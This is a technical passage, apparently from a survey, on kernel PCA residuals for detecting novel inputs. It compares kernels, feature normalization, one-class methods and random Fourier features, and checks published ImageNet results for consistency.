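The linear kernel separates only flat subspaces through the origin, so it can separate a whole line through the origin but not a segment of it. The Gaussian kernel separates the unit circle, because (‖x‖² − 1)exp(−γ‖x‖²) is one of its functions and is zero only there. But it does not separate a filled disc, because all its functions are analytic, and an analytic function that is zero throughout a disc is zero everywhere. With every component kept and enough training data from a disc, the Gaussian residual therefore shrinks towards 0 at every point of the plane, including points far away. In that case, discarding components is necessary to detect novel inputs, as well as a way to reduce computation. The Abel kernel,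 exp(−‖a − b‖/σ), uses the distance instead of its square and separates every closed set.

For finite samples, De Vito and colleagues suppress directions whose eigenvalue, divided by N, falls below a cut-off, and accept any input whose residual is no larger than the largest training residual. They regard Hoffmann's method as essentially a special case. The accepted region converges to the true region if the kernel separates that region, the data space is compact, and the cut-off shrinks to 0 no faster than log N/√N. This limits how fast a detector should add components as data accumulate, but it doesn't set the constant, so it doesn't give a value of q for any particular data set.

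### One-class support vector machines and kernel null spaces

A one-class support vector machine finds the hyperplane in kernel space that separates the mapped training vectors from the origin by the widest margin, while letting a preset share of them fall on the wrong side. Its score is a weighted sum of similarities to the training vectors, often with many weights at zero. It is therefore a Parzen estimate with unequal weights, and it lacks the projection term that the kernel PCA residual subtracts. On the circle, symmetry makes the four weights equal, so at γ = 1 the centre again scores as more familiar than the training points, whatever the preset share. In the experiments of Friguet and Chapel, the machine had a lower AUROC than the kernel PCA residual on all six data sets. The gap ranged from 1 point on the Banana data with 500 training examples to 22 points on the Mushroom data with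 50 (75.35% against 97.80%). *Outlier Detection with One-class Kernel Fisher Discriminants* argues that estimating only a boundary gives no formal definition of an outlier unless the user assumes in advance what fraction of the data are outliers, an assumption that is hard to justify.

Bodesheim, Freytag and colleagues (2013), in *Kernel Null Space Methods for Novelty Detection*, use class labels. From C classes they compute C − 1 directions in kernel space that project all training examples of a class to a single point, with a different point for each class. The novelty score is the distance from a new input's projection to the nearest class point. For a single class, they separate the data from the origin by finding the one direction that projects every training vector to the value 1. The score is then |1 − 1ᵀK⁻¹k_z|, where 1ᵀ is a row of ones. This is the difference between 1 and the prediction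 of a Gaussian process trained on the value 1 everywhere, whereas the all-component residual is the same process's variance. Bodesheim and colleagues say that their method, unlike kernel PCA, needs no density estimation or clustering within the subspace. That is an advantage over detectors that use the kernel PCA coordinates, but not over the residual, which is already a distance. They report that their method outperformed all the others they tested on multi-class novelty detection with images from Caltech-256 and ImageNet.

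The table below compares the scores on the circle at γ = 1. The kernel PCA columns give squared residuals, and "halfway" is the point on the circle midway between two neighbouring training points.

| Vector | No components | Two components | All components, uncentred | One-class null space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training points | 0.678 | 0.187 | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway, familiar | 0.733 | 0.453 | 0.451 | 0.085 |
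| (0,0), novel | 0.586 | 0.586 | 0.580 | 0.142 |
| (10,0), novel | 1.322 | 1.322 | 1 | 1 |

### Hoffmann's experiments

Hoffmann's 2005 thesis tests how the number of components affects the score, using shapes in the plane. The ring-line-square set has 850 points and a spiral-like vortex has 700, spread uniformly over known regions (Hoffmann 2005, *Methods*). He fitted kernel PCA to all the points with a Gaussian width σ of 0.3. He then drew the contour of constant score that enclosed the same area as the true region, and measured the share of data points inside it. A perfect score would put 100% of the points inside.

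Hoffmann (2005) reports in *Spherical compared to cylindrical potential* that increasing the number of components from 0 to 40 raised the share of points the contour captured from 68.2% to 93.7% on the ring-line-square set and from 25.6% to 95.0% on the vortex set. The 40 components explained 94.5% of the variance in kernel space for ring-line-square and 99.0% for vortex. On the ring-line-square set, quality stopped improving at about 30 components.

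Hoffmann (2005, *Discussion*) concludes that the residual is better than the Parzen estimate because a few directions in kernel space hold most of the data's variance. The gains are large, but both scores used σ = 0.3. In his own tests with components on the vortex, the best width was near 0.1, so the Parzen estimate's kernel was about three times too wide. Part of its 25.6% probably comes from the width rather than the missing components.

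He also found that a mixture of small linear PCA models did better than kernel PCA at completing partial patterns in data from a simulated robot arm. He suggests that round Gaussian bumps are inefficient at covering elongated structures that a single ellipsoid can describe.

For real data the published claim is more modest. *Kernel PCA for novelty detection* describes performance on handwritten digits and breast-cancer cytology as "competitive".

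### A test with a controlled false-alarm rate

To interpret a residual of 0.4, one needs to know what residuals familiar inputs produce. Training residuals can't show this when the detector keeps every component, because they are all 0 and any new input's residual would exceed them. *Anomaly Detection with Score Functions Based on the Reconstruction Error* (Chapel and Friguet, 2014) solves this by leaving out each training vector in turn and computing its residual from the others. The squared leave-one-out residual of vector i is 1 divided by the i-th diagonal entry of K⁻¹, so inverting K once gives all of these residuals.

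The p-value of a new input is the share of training vectors whose leave-one-out residual is at least as large as the input's residual. The test flags the input if the p-value is at most α, the false-alarm rate the user will accept.

With the four circle points and γ = 1, each squared leave-one-out residual is 0.964. The centre has a squared residual of 0.580, so its p-value is 1 and the test accepts it. The distant point (10,0) has a squared residual of 1 and a p-value of 0. The four points are so sparse that the hole in the middle doesn't stand out from the gaps between them. With eight evenly spaced points, the squared leave-one-out residuals fall to 0.370 while the centre's drops only to 0.561, so the test flags the centre.

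Friguet and Chapel measured the test's false-alarm rate on the six real data sets. With a target of α = 5%, the rate was between 5.2% and 6.1% with 50 training examples, and between 4.8% and 4.9% with 500 examples on the three sets for which they give results. A competing test based on nearest neighbours raised false alarms on 57.18% of familiar Mushroom examples at the same setting. On handwritten digits, both tests met the target, but the residual test missed 3.60% of anomalies while its competitor missed 8.30%.

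Controlling false alarms doesn't guarantee detection. On the Diabetes data with 100 examples, the residual test kept its false-alarm rate at 5.02% but missed 85.20% of anomalies. Friguet and Chapel describe the method as having no parameters to determine, but someone must first choose the kernel and its width.

### Outliers in the training data

With γ = 1, suppose the training set contains the four circle points and a stray vector at (10,0). The stray vector's similarity to the others is practically zero, so it gets its own direction in kernel space, with eigenvalue 1.058. The two directions that describe the circle have eigenvalue 0.982, so the stray vector's direction becomes the first component, and q = 2 leaves room for only one of the circle's directions. The residual at (10,0) becomes 0, making it the most familiar point in the plane, while two of the genuine training points return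 to a squared residual of 0.678, above the centre's 0.585. A third component restores the circle's missing direction, but the detector still accepts (10,0).

The Gaussian kernel limits the damage an outlier can do, because every mapped vector has length 1. An isolated outlier contributes an eigenvalue of about 1 however far away it is, whereas in linear PCA its contribution grows with the square of its distance. Eigenvalues that reflect structure in the data grow with the number of examples. If each of the four circle points appeared 100 times, their two main eigenvalues would be about 98. Dropping components with eigenvalues near 1 or below therefore removes the effect of isolated outliers, but not of a cluster of similar ones. The leave-one-out residuals help find isolated outliers before fitting, since theirs are close to 1.

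Regularization has a similar effect without a hard cut-off. With K + sI in place of K, an isolated training vector has a squared score of s/(1 + s), and each member of a group of 100 near-identical vectors has s/(100 + s). At s = 1 these are 0.5 and about 0.01, so the isolated vector no longer scores as low as the dense group. Friguet and Chapel suggest regularizing for this reason when the data are noisy. The code accompanying *Kernel PCA for novelty detection* takes a simpler approach and lets the user choose how many training points fall outside the boundary.

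Robust variants change how the components are fitted. Ordinary PCA picks the direction with the largest sum of squared coordinates, which gives extreme points extra weight. L1-norm kernel PCA, the subject of *L1 norm based KPCA for novelty detection*, sums absolute values instead. In the five-point example, the first ordinary component lies entirely along the outlier's direction, while the first L1 component has only 18% of its squared length along that direction, so the outlier has less influence on the fit.

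### Choosing γ and q without novel examples

Hoffmann recommends using the explained variance in kernel space to choose q, the number of components, and sees no use in extracting more once that variance reaches 99%. The kernel width, set by γ, has to be chosen first because the resulting q depends on it. With a very narrow kernel, reaching 99% takes about 99% of all N − 1 components, and the detector memorizes its training set.

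Hoffmann sets σ to between 10% and 50% of the square root of the total variance V, the sum of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues after division by N. Under the usual convention γ = 1/(2σ²), this puts γ between 2/V and 50/V. The average squared distance between two random training vectors is 2V, and at that distance their similarity would be between e⁻⁴ and e⁻¹⁰⁰. That works for 850 points in a plane because each has close neighbours. In thousands of dimensions, the nearest neighbour is often not much closer than a random vector, so the smallest σ values in this range would turn K into the identity.

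Another approach picks the γ that maximises the leave-one-out likelihood of the training vectors under the Parzen estimate. For the four circle points, this gives γ ≈ 0.43. With two components, the squared residual is then 0.082 at the training points, at most 0.132 on the circle and 0.202 at the centre, a clearer separation than at γ = 1. The approach fails for network features because it puts γ near m/(2d²), where d is the typical distance to a close neighbour. The similarity between close neighbours is then about e^(−m/2), which for m = 2048 is e⁻¹⁰²⁴, and a computer rounds this to zero. Setting γ to 1 divided by the median squared distance between training vectors avoids this, because the similarity at that distance is then e⁻¹, or 0.37, in any dimension.

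Held-out familiar inputs can reveal a kernel that is too narrow. If the principal subspace reproduces much of the training vectors' squared length in kernel space but almost none of the held-out vectors', the components describe individual examples rather than the region they come from. This check cannot detect a kernel that is too wide, because the subspace then reproduces familiar and novel inputs alike. Choosing how tightly the boundary should fit requires an assumption about where novel inputs fall. In two dimensions, one can choose the settings whose boundary encloses the least area while accepting 95% of held-out inputs. This amounts to assuming that novel inputs are uniformly distributed. In 2048 dimensions, nearly all of a uniform sample would lie far from the training features, so almost any settings would reject it.

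## Normalizing feature length and choosing a kernel

The linear residual depends on a feature vector's length as well as its direction. Suppose the mean is (0,0) and the principal subspace is the horizontal axis. The vectors (3,4) and (1.5,2) point in the same direction, but their residuals are 4 and 2, so a threshold of 3 flags the first and accepts the second. If novel inputs tend to produce short feature vectors, the detector will accept many of them as familiar just because they are short.

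Dividing each vector by its length removes the difference, because both vectors become (0.6,0.8), with a residual of 0.8. This step is called cosine normalization, and ordinary PCA on the normalized vectors is called cosine PCA. The detector normalizes each new feature vector the same way before scoring it. Fang and colleagues proposed this method for detecting novel inputs in 2024 under the name CoP. They found that it works best when the kept directions explain around 90% of the variance.

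Halving a feature vector z exactly halves its residual only if the mean μ lies in the principal subspace. Let P = I − UUᵀ, which removes the part of a vector inside that subspace. Multiplying z by c changes the residual from ‖Pz − Pμ‖ to ‖cPz − Pμ‖, which approaches ‖Pμ‖ as c shrinks to 0. In ResNet-50, the mean is far from the origin because each feature is an average of non-negative activations. But when familiar vectors vary in length, they vary roughly along the direction of the mean, so PCA probably keeps most of that direction. Pμ is then small, and short vectors have small residuals.

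Feature length affects the PCA fit as well as the novelty score. If the features have zero mean, doubling a training vector's length quadruples its contribution to the covariance matrix, so the longest vectors largely determine which directions PCA keeps. Normalization gives all the vectors the same length.

### Raw and normalized features on ImageNet

Fang and colleagues compared the two versions on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K:

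| Novel inputs | FPR95, raw | FPR95, normalized | AUROC, raw | AUROC, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 95.46% | 67.25% | 52.01% | 83.41% |
| SUN | 97.98% | 75.53% | 44.86% | 79.93% |
| Places | 97.99% | 82.48% | 45.19% | 73.83% |
| Textures | 46.22% | 8.33% | 87.77% | 98.29% |
| Average | 84.41% | 58.40% | 57.46% | 83.86% |

On SUN and Places, the raw residual does worse than chance. A random SUN photograph has a smaller residual than a random ImageNet photograph about 55% of the time. These scenes systematically look familiar, possibly because their feature vectors are short.

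Normalization helps on all four sets. The gain on iNaturalist is the most trustworthy because that set contains few ImageNet objects. Even so, cosine PCA still accepts two-thirds of its plant photographs. The raw residual already works fairly well on Textures, presumably because the features of many texture images point well away from the principal subspace.

*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports a smaller test with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and a different network. Averaged over five novel data sets, normalization lowered the FPR95 of PCA from 69.84% to 40.22% and raised its AUROC from 74.82% to 91.28%. Two of its authors also worked on the 2024 paper, so this is not an independent replication.

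### Short vectors or a shifted mean?

Fang and colleagues (2025) agree that unequal lengths are the problem, but they propose a different mechanism. They point out that PCA subtracts the mean of the familiar features from every input, including novel ones. Because novel features have different lengths, they have a different mean, so subtracting the familiar mean does not centre them. This, they argue, produces misleading projections. They plot the feature means for CIFAR-10 and two novel sets, and show that normalization brings the familiar and novel means much closer together.

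It is hard to see why this offset would hurt detection. A detector has no need to centre novel features, and a novel input far from the familiar mean ought to be easier to catch. Let ν be the mean of the novel features. Their average squared residual then splits into two parts:

average of ‖P(z − μ)‖² = ‖P(ν − μ)‖² + average of ‖P(z − ν)‖².

The offset between the means appears only in the first part, which can't be negative, so the offset can't lower the average squared residual of novel inputs. The second part is the spread of the novel features around their own mean. Short vectors reduce this spread, and halving every novel vector divides it by four.

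Suppose the familiar mean is (10,0), a typical familiar vector is (10,2), and the principal subspace is horizontal. The novel mean is (5,0) and a typical novel vector is (5,1.5). The familiar vector's residual is 2 and the novel vector's is 1.5, so the detector ranks the novel vector as more familiar. Centring the novel vector on its own mean would leave its residual at 1.5, because the means differ only along the direction PCA kept. Doubling the novel vector's length would raise its residual to 3, and the detector would then rank it as less familiar.

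The equation describes averages, but detection depends on how individual inputs rank, so the cause of poor detection should be tested by experiment. One test would be to centre the raw features of a novel set on that set's own mean. Detection should improve if the shifted mean is the problem, and stay as poor or get worse if short vectors are the problem.

Another test would be to multiply the novel features by a constant and leave the familiar ones alone. Lengthening short novel vectors should help at first under either explanation, since it also moves the novel mean towards the familiar one. Once the novel vectors are longer than the familiar ones, detection should get worse again if the shifted-mean explanation is right, but keep improving if the scaling explanation is right.

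Fang and Tao seem closer to the scaling explanation in their later work. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which they co-wrote, distinguishes normalization, which removes differences in magnitude from the projection and the residual, from centring, which removes the mean before the method looks for directions of variation.

### Dividing the residual by length

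Guan and colleagues had already tried a correction for length in 2023. They fitted PCA to raw features, computed the usual residual and divided it by the length of the feature vector:

e_reg(z) = ‖P(z − μ)‖ / ‖z‖.

In the example above, this turns the residuals 2 and 1.5 into 0.20 and 0.29, which puts them in the right order. If the mean is zero and the subspace is the same, the result equals the cosine PCA residual. Otherwise the two differ, because Guan and colleagues normalize after subtracting the mean and cosine PCA normalizes before.

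Their score therefore still depends on length. In the first linear example, with mean (4,2) and the horizontal direction kept, the vector (7,6) has a residual of 4 and a length of 9.22, so its score is 0.43. Halving the vector's length lowers the score to 0.22, but reducing it to a tenth, (0.7,0.6), raises the score to 1.52. As the vector shrinks towards zero, its residual approaches 2, the mean's distance from the axis, while the residual is divided by an ever smaller length. Cosine PCA gives all three vectors the same score.

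This difference makes e_reg useful for separating the two explanations. It keeps the raw mean and the subspace fitted to raw features, so any offset between familiar and novel features remains, and it corrects only the scale of the residual. If e_reg detects novel inputs about as well as cosine PCA, the shifted mean can't be the main problem.

The evidence on this is indirect. According to Fang and colleagues, Guan and colleagues judged e_reg insufficient by itself and multiplied it into existing scores. With the energy score, for example, the combined score is (1 − e_reg) times the energy. Fang and colleagues put cosine PCA into the same formula and compared average FPR95 on the ImageNet test:

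| Existing score | Alone | With e_reg | With cosine PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 66.95% | 62.71% | 62.28% |
| Energy | 58.41% | 49.50% | 47.02% |
| ReAct (energy after clipping large activations) | 31.43% | 18.66% | 19.73% |
| BATS (another clipping method) | 44.01% | 33.23% | 30.29% |

The two corrections are never more than 3 points apart, and e_reg does better with ReAct. This suggests one can get most of the benefit of normalization while keeping the raw mean, which favours the scaling explanation. However, the existing score accounts for much of each combination's performance, so comparing the two residuals alone would give stronger evidence.

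### The same correction in another detector

A Mahalanobis detector fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, with one covariance matrix Σ for all classes. Its novelty score is the distance to the nearest class mean,

min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ_c).

The Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of Σ to give more weight to deviations along directions in which familiar features vary little. The PCA residual counts only deviations along these low-variance directions, while the Mahalanobis distance also includes deviations along high-variance ones.

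In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) normalized the features before fitting this detector. They tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five sets of novel inputs. Normalization lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% and helped 41 of the 44 models.

Müller and Hein also looked at why. In a SwinV2-B, a type of vision transformer, the unnormalized score rises with feature length for both familiar and novel inputs. Many novel inputs have short features, so the detector accepts them. When they rescaled the novel features, lengthening them improved detection and shortening them made it worse. This is the rescaling test for a related detector, and the result fits the scaling explanation. It would rule out the shifted mean more firmly if detection kept improving once the novel features were longer than the familiar ones.

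A black or single-colour image often produces small activations, and so a short feature vector, because it contains little for the network to respond to. On 17 kinds of synthetic image, the unnormalized detector had an FPR95 of 10% or more on 10 kinds with a SwinV2 and on 14 with a CLIP-trained vision transformer. With normalization, both counts fell to zero.

Normalization did not help three of the models. Two are vision transformers trained with a particular mix of augmentation and regularization, and their feature lengths already vary about as little as the Gaussian model predicts. The third is a ResNet-50, whose FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. On a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, however, FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. In the ImageNet experiments of *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which used another ResNet-50, it fell from 83.41%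 to 49.54%. The benefit depends on how the network was trained, so a result from one ResNet-50 may not hold for another.

Part of the gain may also be specific to the Mahalanobis distance, which assumes that features are Gaussian and that classes have the same variance. Müller and Hein show that normalization brings the features closer to meeting both assumptions. The PCA residual does not use class variances.

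### What normalization discards

After normalization, a detector can't distinguish vectors that point in the same direction. In the example with four training points on the circle of radius 1, the novel points (5,0) and (10,0) both become (1,0), which is one of the training points. The Gaussian kernel had easily flagged (10,0) before. The centre, (0,0), can't be normalized because that would require dividing by zero.

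This loss matters when length itself distinguishes novel inputs from familiar ones. Fang and colleagues report a clear difference in feature length between the two for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so cosine PCA discards useful information. They also describe DML, a detector that splits the classifier's largest output into a part for direction and a part for length. Its developers found that both parts contribute to detection. Multiplying a cosine residual by the energy score also restores some information about length, because longer feature vectors generally produce larger classifier outputs.

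Feature length is not a reliable sign of novelty across networks. Müller and Hein cite earlier work in which novel inputs typically had shorter features, but find that this doesn't hold in general. A rule that treats short features as novel can therefore fail when the network changes. Cosine PCA ignores length, so it needs no such rule, but it misses inputs whose features are unusual only in length.

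### Is cosine PCA nonlinear?

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is a kernel, with the mapping φ(z) = z/‖z‖, so cosine PCA is a form of kernel PCA. The mapping is nonlinear because normalizing the sum of two vectors does not generally give the sum of the normalized vectors. In slides for the 2024 conference, Fang and colleagues present the cosine kernel as part of a nonlinear method for data that ordinary PCA can't fit.

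However, PCA still fits a flat subspace to the normalized vectors, in the same m dimensions as before. The subspace looks curved only in terms of the raw features. Suppose the normalized training vectors are (0.8,0.6) and (−0.8,0.6). Their mean is (0,0.6), and PCA keeps the horizontal direction. A raw vector then has zero residual if its height is 0.6 times its length, and the vectors that meet this condition lie on two rays that form a V. If there is a third dimension and PCA keeps both horizontal directions, the zero-residual vectors form a circular cone.

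This curvature comes from ignoring length, so it can't adapt to data whose directions form a curve. The four points on the circle already have length 1, so normalization doesn't change them. When cosine PCA keeps one direction, it gives them residuals of 0, 0, 1 and 1, the same as linear PCA.

When comparing flat and curved subspaces, it therefore makes more sense to count cosine PCA as a flat method with a preprocessing step. The fall in average FPR95 from 84.41% to 58.40% is evidence that feature length was a problem, but not that familiar features lie on a curved surface.

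### The cosine-Gaussian kernel

Applying a Gaussian kernel to the normalized vectors makes the subspace curved in the fuller sense. For two vectors a and b at an angle θ, the squared distance between their normalized versions is 1 + 1 − 2 cos θ. The cosine-Gaussian kernel is therefore

k(a,b) = exp(−2γ(1 − cos θ)).

It depends only on the angle. With γ = 1 its values compare with the cosine kernel as follows:

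| Angle | Squared distance after normalization | Cosine kernel | Cosine-Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 1 | 0.5 | 0.368 |
| 90° | 2 | 0 | 0.135 |
| 180° | 4 | −1 | 0.018 |

ResNet-50 features have no negative entries, so the angle between two of them never exceeds 90° and the kernel never falls below exp(−2γ).

Expanding the exponential shows what the Gaussian adds to cosine PCA:

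k(a,b) = exp(−2γ) × (1 + 2γ cos θ + 2γ² cos² θ + …).

Centring removes the constant term. The next term is a constant multiple of the cosine kernel and would reproduce cosine PCA by itself. The squared cosine lets the subspace follow quadratic shapes, and higher powers allow more complicated ones. The squared term's coefficient is γ times the linear term's, so γ controls how far the method departs from cosine PCA. In the limit as γ goes to 0, the two methods rank inputs identically.

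The four training points in the circle example with γ = 1 already have length 1, so this kernel leaves their squared residuals at 0.187 and those of other points on the circle below 0.454. But it lowers the squared residual of the point (10,0) from 1.322 under the plain Gaussian kernel to 0.187, the same as that of the training points.

Fang and colleagues chose the kernel by analyzing a nearest-neighbour detector. The detector normalizes all feature vectors and scores a new input by its distance to the nearest (or k-th nearest) training vector. It works notably worse without normalization, which suggested the cosine kernel. It works well with Euclidean distance, which suggested a kernel that preserves distances, such as the Gaussian kernel, which decreases as distance increases.

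The reason for normalizing is sound, but the argument about distance doesn't favour the Gaussian kernel over the cosine kernel. The squared distance between unit vectors is 2 − 2 cos θ, so the cosine kernel already determines every distance. With the Gaussian kernel, similarity falls off quickly with angle, so the residual depends more on the training vectors closest to the input, as in a nearest-neighbour search. Whether this improves detection has to be tested.

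In the ImageNet experiments, adding the Gaussian kernel to cosine PCA lowered the average FPR95 from 58.40% to 48.60%. FPR95 fell from 67.25% to 50.07% on iNaturalist, from 75.53% to 62.56% on SUN, and from 82.48% to 72.76% on Places, but rose slightly on Textures, from 8.33% to 9.02%. The largest improvement was on iNaturalist, the set with the least contamination.

### Comparing kernels with and without normalization

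The papers test two other kernels. The Laplacian kernel, exp(−γ‖a − b‖₁), replaces the squared distance with the sum of the absolute differences between entries. The polynomial kernel is (aᵀb + c)^d for some constant c and power d.

Computing any of these exactly for 1.28 million training images is impractical, so Fang and colleagues approximated each in two ways. One uses random functions, and the other, the Nyström approximation, uses similarities to selected training examples. Each cell gives the average FPR95 and then the average AUROC, both in percent:

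| Kernel | Raw, random | Raw, Nyström | Normalized, random | Normalized, Nyström |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 96.91 / 47.22 | 86.33 / 64.65 | 68.01 / 77.95 | 58.42 / 83.79 |
| Laplacian | 94.82 / 50.17 | 81.41 / 38.72 | 62.54 / 80.60 | 54.05 / 86.71 |
| Gaussian | 94.88 / 50.60 | 38.15 / 35.44 | 48.60 / 87.53 | 38.15 / 91.02 |

Without a further kernel, which needs no approximation, the figures are 84.41 / 57.46 for raw features and 58.40 / 83.86 for normalized ones.

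The random columns give a rough split of the gain between normalization and the Gaussian kernel. Switching from linear PCA on raw features to the cosine-Gaussian kernel lowers FPR95 by 35.8 points, with 26.0 from normalization and 9.8 from the Gaussian. Normalization accounts for a larger share of the AUROC gain, with 26.4 points compared with 3.7 for the Gaussian.

In the Nyström results, the normalized Laplacian kernel reaches 54.05%, more than 4 points better than cosine PCA, so the Gaussian is not the only kernel that helps. Fang and colleagues conclude that the Laplacian and polynomial kernels do not improve on the cosine kernel alone, but that is true only of the random columns.

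The normalized polynomial kernel also does much better with Nyström, at 58.42% compared with 68.01%. On each of the four novel sets, its FPR95 is within 0.3 points of cosine PCA's. Fang and colleagues attribute its poor result to its failure to preserve distances, but this can't be the whole reason, because aᵀb is a function of distance for unit vectors. The random approximation seems to cause much of the error. A large c would also explain the near-tie with cosine PCA, because the polynomial is then almost linear in cos θ.

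The Nyström version takes its examples from the training images the classifier is least sure about. That choice affects detection, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the differences between the columns either.

### Why the Gaussian kernel fails on raw features

With random functions, the Gaussian kernel on raw features performs near chance on every novel set, with an FPR95 of 94.46% to 95.17% and an AUROC of 50.33% to 50.83%. Fang and colleagues take this as evidence that the cosine kernel is essential.

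But the result is worse than linear PCA's FPR95 of 84.41%, which a Gaussian kernel should match when γ is small enough. A search that included such values would therefore have reached an FPR95 of about 84% or better. A kernel that is far too narrow produces a chance-level result.

A value of γ that suits normalized features can be useless for raw ones, because normalization changes the distances that γ scales. For example, two raw feature vectors of length 20 at an angle of 60° have a squared distance of 400, which normalization reduces to 1. With γ = 1, the similarity is 0.37 for the normalized pair and e⁻⁴⁰⁰ for the raw pair. Getting a similarity of 0.37 for the raw pair requires γ = 0.0025.

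The method is sensitive to γ, and Fang and colleagues recommend tuning γ carefully for each familiar data set. But they plot detection performance against γ only for normalized features. The same plot for raw features would show whether the Gaussian kernel needs normalization or just a different γ. The median-distance rule would give a reasonable starting value for γ.

With a well-chosen γ, the Gaussian kernel on raw vectors might outperform linear PCA. On the circle, it flagged both the centre and the distant point, though neither differs from the training points in direction. It can distinguish familiar lengths from unfamiliar ones, whereas the linear residual tends to be smaller for shorter vectors. The lengths of real features may still vary too much for one kernel width to suit them all. The ablation doesn't test this, so it is evidence that normalization helps, but not that it is necessary.

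The raw Gaussian result with the Nyström approximation is an apparent counterexample, with an average FPR95 of 38.15%, as good as any in the table, but its AUROC of 35.44% is incompatible with that figure unless many inputs have tied scores. An FPR95 of 38.15% means that the threshold rejects 61.85% of novel inputs while accepting 95% of familiar ones. Every pair of a rejected novel input and an accepted familiar one is ranked correctly. These pairs make up 0.95 × 61.85%, or 58.8%, of all novel-familiar pairs, so the AUROC must be at least 58.8%.

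The reported figures also fail this check on each novel set separately. On Textures, an FPR95 of 24.82% requires an AUROC of at least 71.4%, but the reported AUROC is 42.32%. The average FPR95 is also the same as the normalized version's to two decimals, although the figures for the individual sets differ.

Tied scores could explain the contradiction, because the FPR95 then depends on whether the code accepts or rejects inputs whose scores equal the threshold. A kernel that is too narrow would produce such ties, because all inputs whose similarities to every selected example round to zero get the same score. A mistake in the code or the table is also possible. In any of these cases, the row is not usable evidence about the Gaussian kernel on raw features.

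## Random Fourier features

Hoffmann's formula gives the exact kernel PCA residual, but for ImageNet-1K it requires a 6.6-terabyte kernel matrix, and a full eigendecomposition takes time proportional to N³, where N is the number of training images. A detector needs only the leading q eigenvectors, and computing just those cuts the time to roughly qN², as Ullah, Mianjy and colleagues (2018) note in *Streaming Kernel PCA with Õ(√n) Random Features*, but the matrix stays the same size. Scoring a new image also requires comparing its feature vector with every training vector, which takes about 2.6 billion multiplications.

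These costs arise because the kernel works on pairs of examples. Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, proposed giving each example a list of M numbers, chosen so that the inner product of two examples' lists is close to their kernel value. A detector can then run ordinary PCA on the lists.

### From a kernel to random cosines

The method applies to any continuous kernel that depends only on the difference a − b and equals 1 when a = b. By Bochner's theorem, every such kernel is the Fourier transform of a probability distribution. For a real-valued kernel this means that

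k(a,b) = average of cos(ωᵀ(a − b)),

where the average is over random vectors ω, called frequencies, from that distribution.

For the Gaussian kernel, the m entries of ω are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation √(2γ), so ωᵀ(a − b) is normal with mean 0 and variance 2γ‖a − b‖². The average cosine of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance v is exp(−v/2), so the average cosine of ωᵀ(a − b) is exp(−γ‖a − b‖²), which is the Gaussian kernel. Fang and colleagues write the distribution of ω as N(0, √(2γ)I), but the second argument in this notation is usually the variance. Reading √(2γ) as the variance gives a Gaussian kernel with width parameter √(γ/2) instead of γ.

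The cosine above still involves a and b together. A random phase u, uniform between 0 and 2π, separates them:

2 cos(ωᵀa + u) cos(ωᵀb + u) = cos(ωᵀ(a − b)) + cos(ωᵀ(a + b) + 2u).

The last term averages to 0 over u, so the product on the left has mean k(a,b), and each of its factors depends on only one of the vectors. With M independent frequencies and phases, the mapping is

ψ(a) = √(2/M) (cos(ω₁ᵀa + u₁), …, cos(ω_Mᵀa + u_M)),

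and ψ(a)ᵀψ(b) is the average of M such products.

With γ = 1, the circle points (1,0) and (0,1) have a true similarity of 0.135. If the first draw is ω = (1.2, −0.5) and u = 1, the cosines are cos 2.2 = −0.589 and cos 0.5 = 0.878, and the estimate is twice their product, −1.03. A single draw can give anything from −2 to 2, so a useful estimate must average thousands of draws.

For the Laplacian kernel, the entries of ω come from a Cauchy distribution instead. The polynomial kernel is not a function of a − b, so Fang and colleagues approximated it with a different random mapping, Tensor Sketch.

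### The detector

Fang and colleagues apply this mapping to cosine-normalized features, which approximates the cosine-Gaussian kernel. They called the method CoRP in 2024. Fitting takes five steps:

1. Divide each training feature vector by its length.
2. Draw M frequencies and M phases once, and keep them for all later steps.
3. Map each normalized vector z to ψ(z).
4. Compute the mean μ of the mapped vectors and their M × M covariance matrix.
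5. Store the q eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of U.

The detector scores a new feature vector by normalizing it, mapping it with the same frequencies and phases, and computing the residual ‖(I − UUᵀ)(ψ(z) − μ)‖.

Because ψ(z) is an ordinary list of numbers, this is the linear residual formula applied to mapped vectors. It needs no kernel matrix, so it avoids the faulty kernel-matrix formula in the papers by Fang and colleagues.

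With M = 4,096, the covariance matrix has 16.8 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes at four bytes each. The program can build it from one batch of images at a time, discarding each batch after use. This takes about NM², or 21 trillion, multiplications, around 300 times as many as the M³ of the eigendecomposition. The program does each computation only once, and the larger one grows only in proportion to N. For much larger M, Ullah and colleagues analyse a streaming method, Oja's algorithm, which updates the q directions after each example and never stores the covariance matrix.

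### The error in one kernel value

The variance of one random product follows from the identity above. The term cos(ωᵀ(a − b)) has variance (1 + k⁴)/2 − k², because doubling the distance between two vectors raises a Gaussian similarity to the fourth power. The term with the random phase adds 1/2, for a total of 1 + k⁴/2 − k², which Sutherland and Schneider (2015) derive in *On the Error of Random Fourier Features*. Averaging M products divides the variance by M, so for small k and M = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/√4,096, or about 0.016.

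An error of this size would hardly matter for the circle at γ = 1, where the squared residuals are 0.187 at the training points and 0.586 at the centre. With 16 random features, the typical error in a small kernel value would be 0.25, and the residual at the centre could easily come out smaller than those at the training points.

The error matters more when the kernel is narrow. Two normalized vectors at an angle of 60° have a similarity of exp(−γ), which falls below 0.016 once γ exceeds about 4.2. Exact kernel PCA can use similarities as small as about 10⁻¹⁶ to rank inputs by their nearest neighbours. With 4,096 random features, the approximation error hides these differences.

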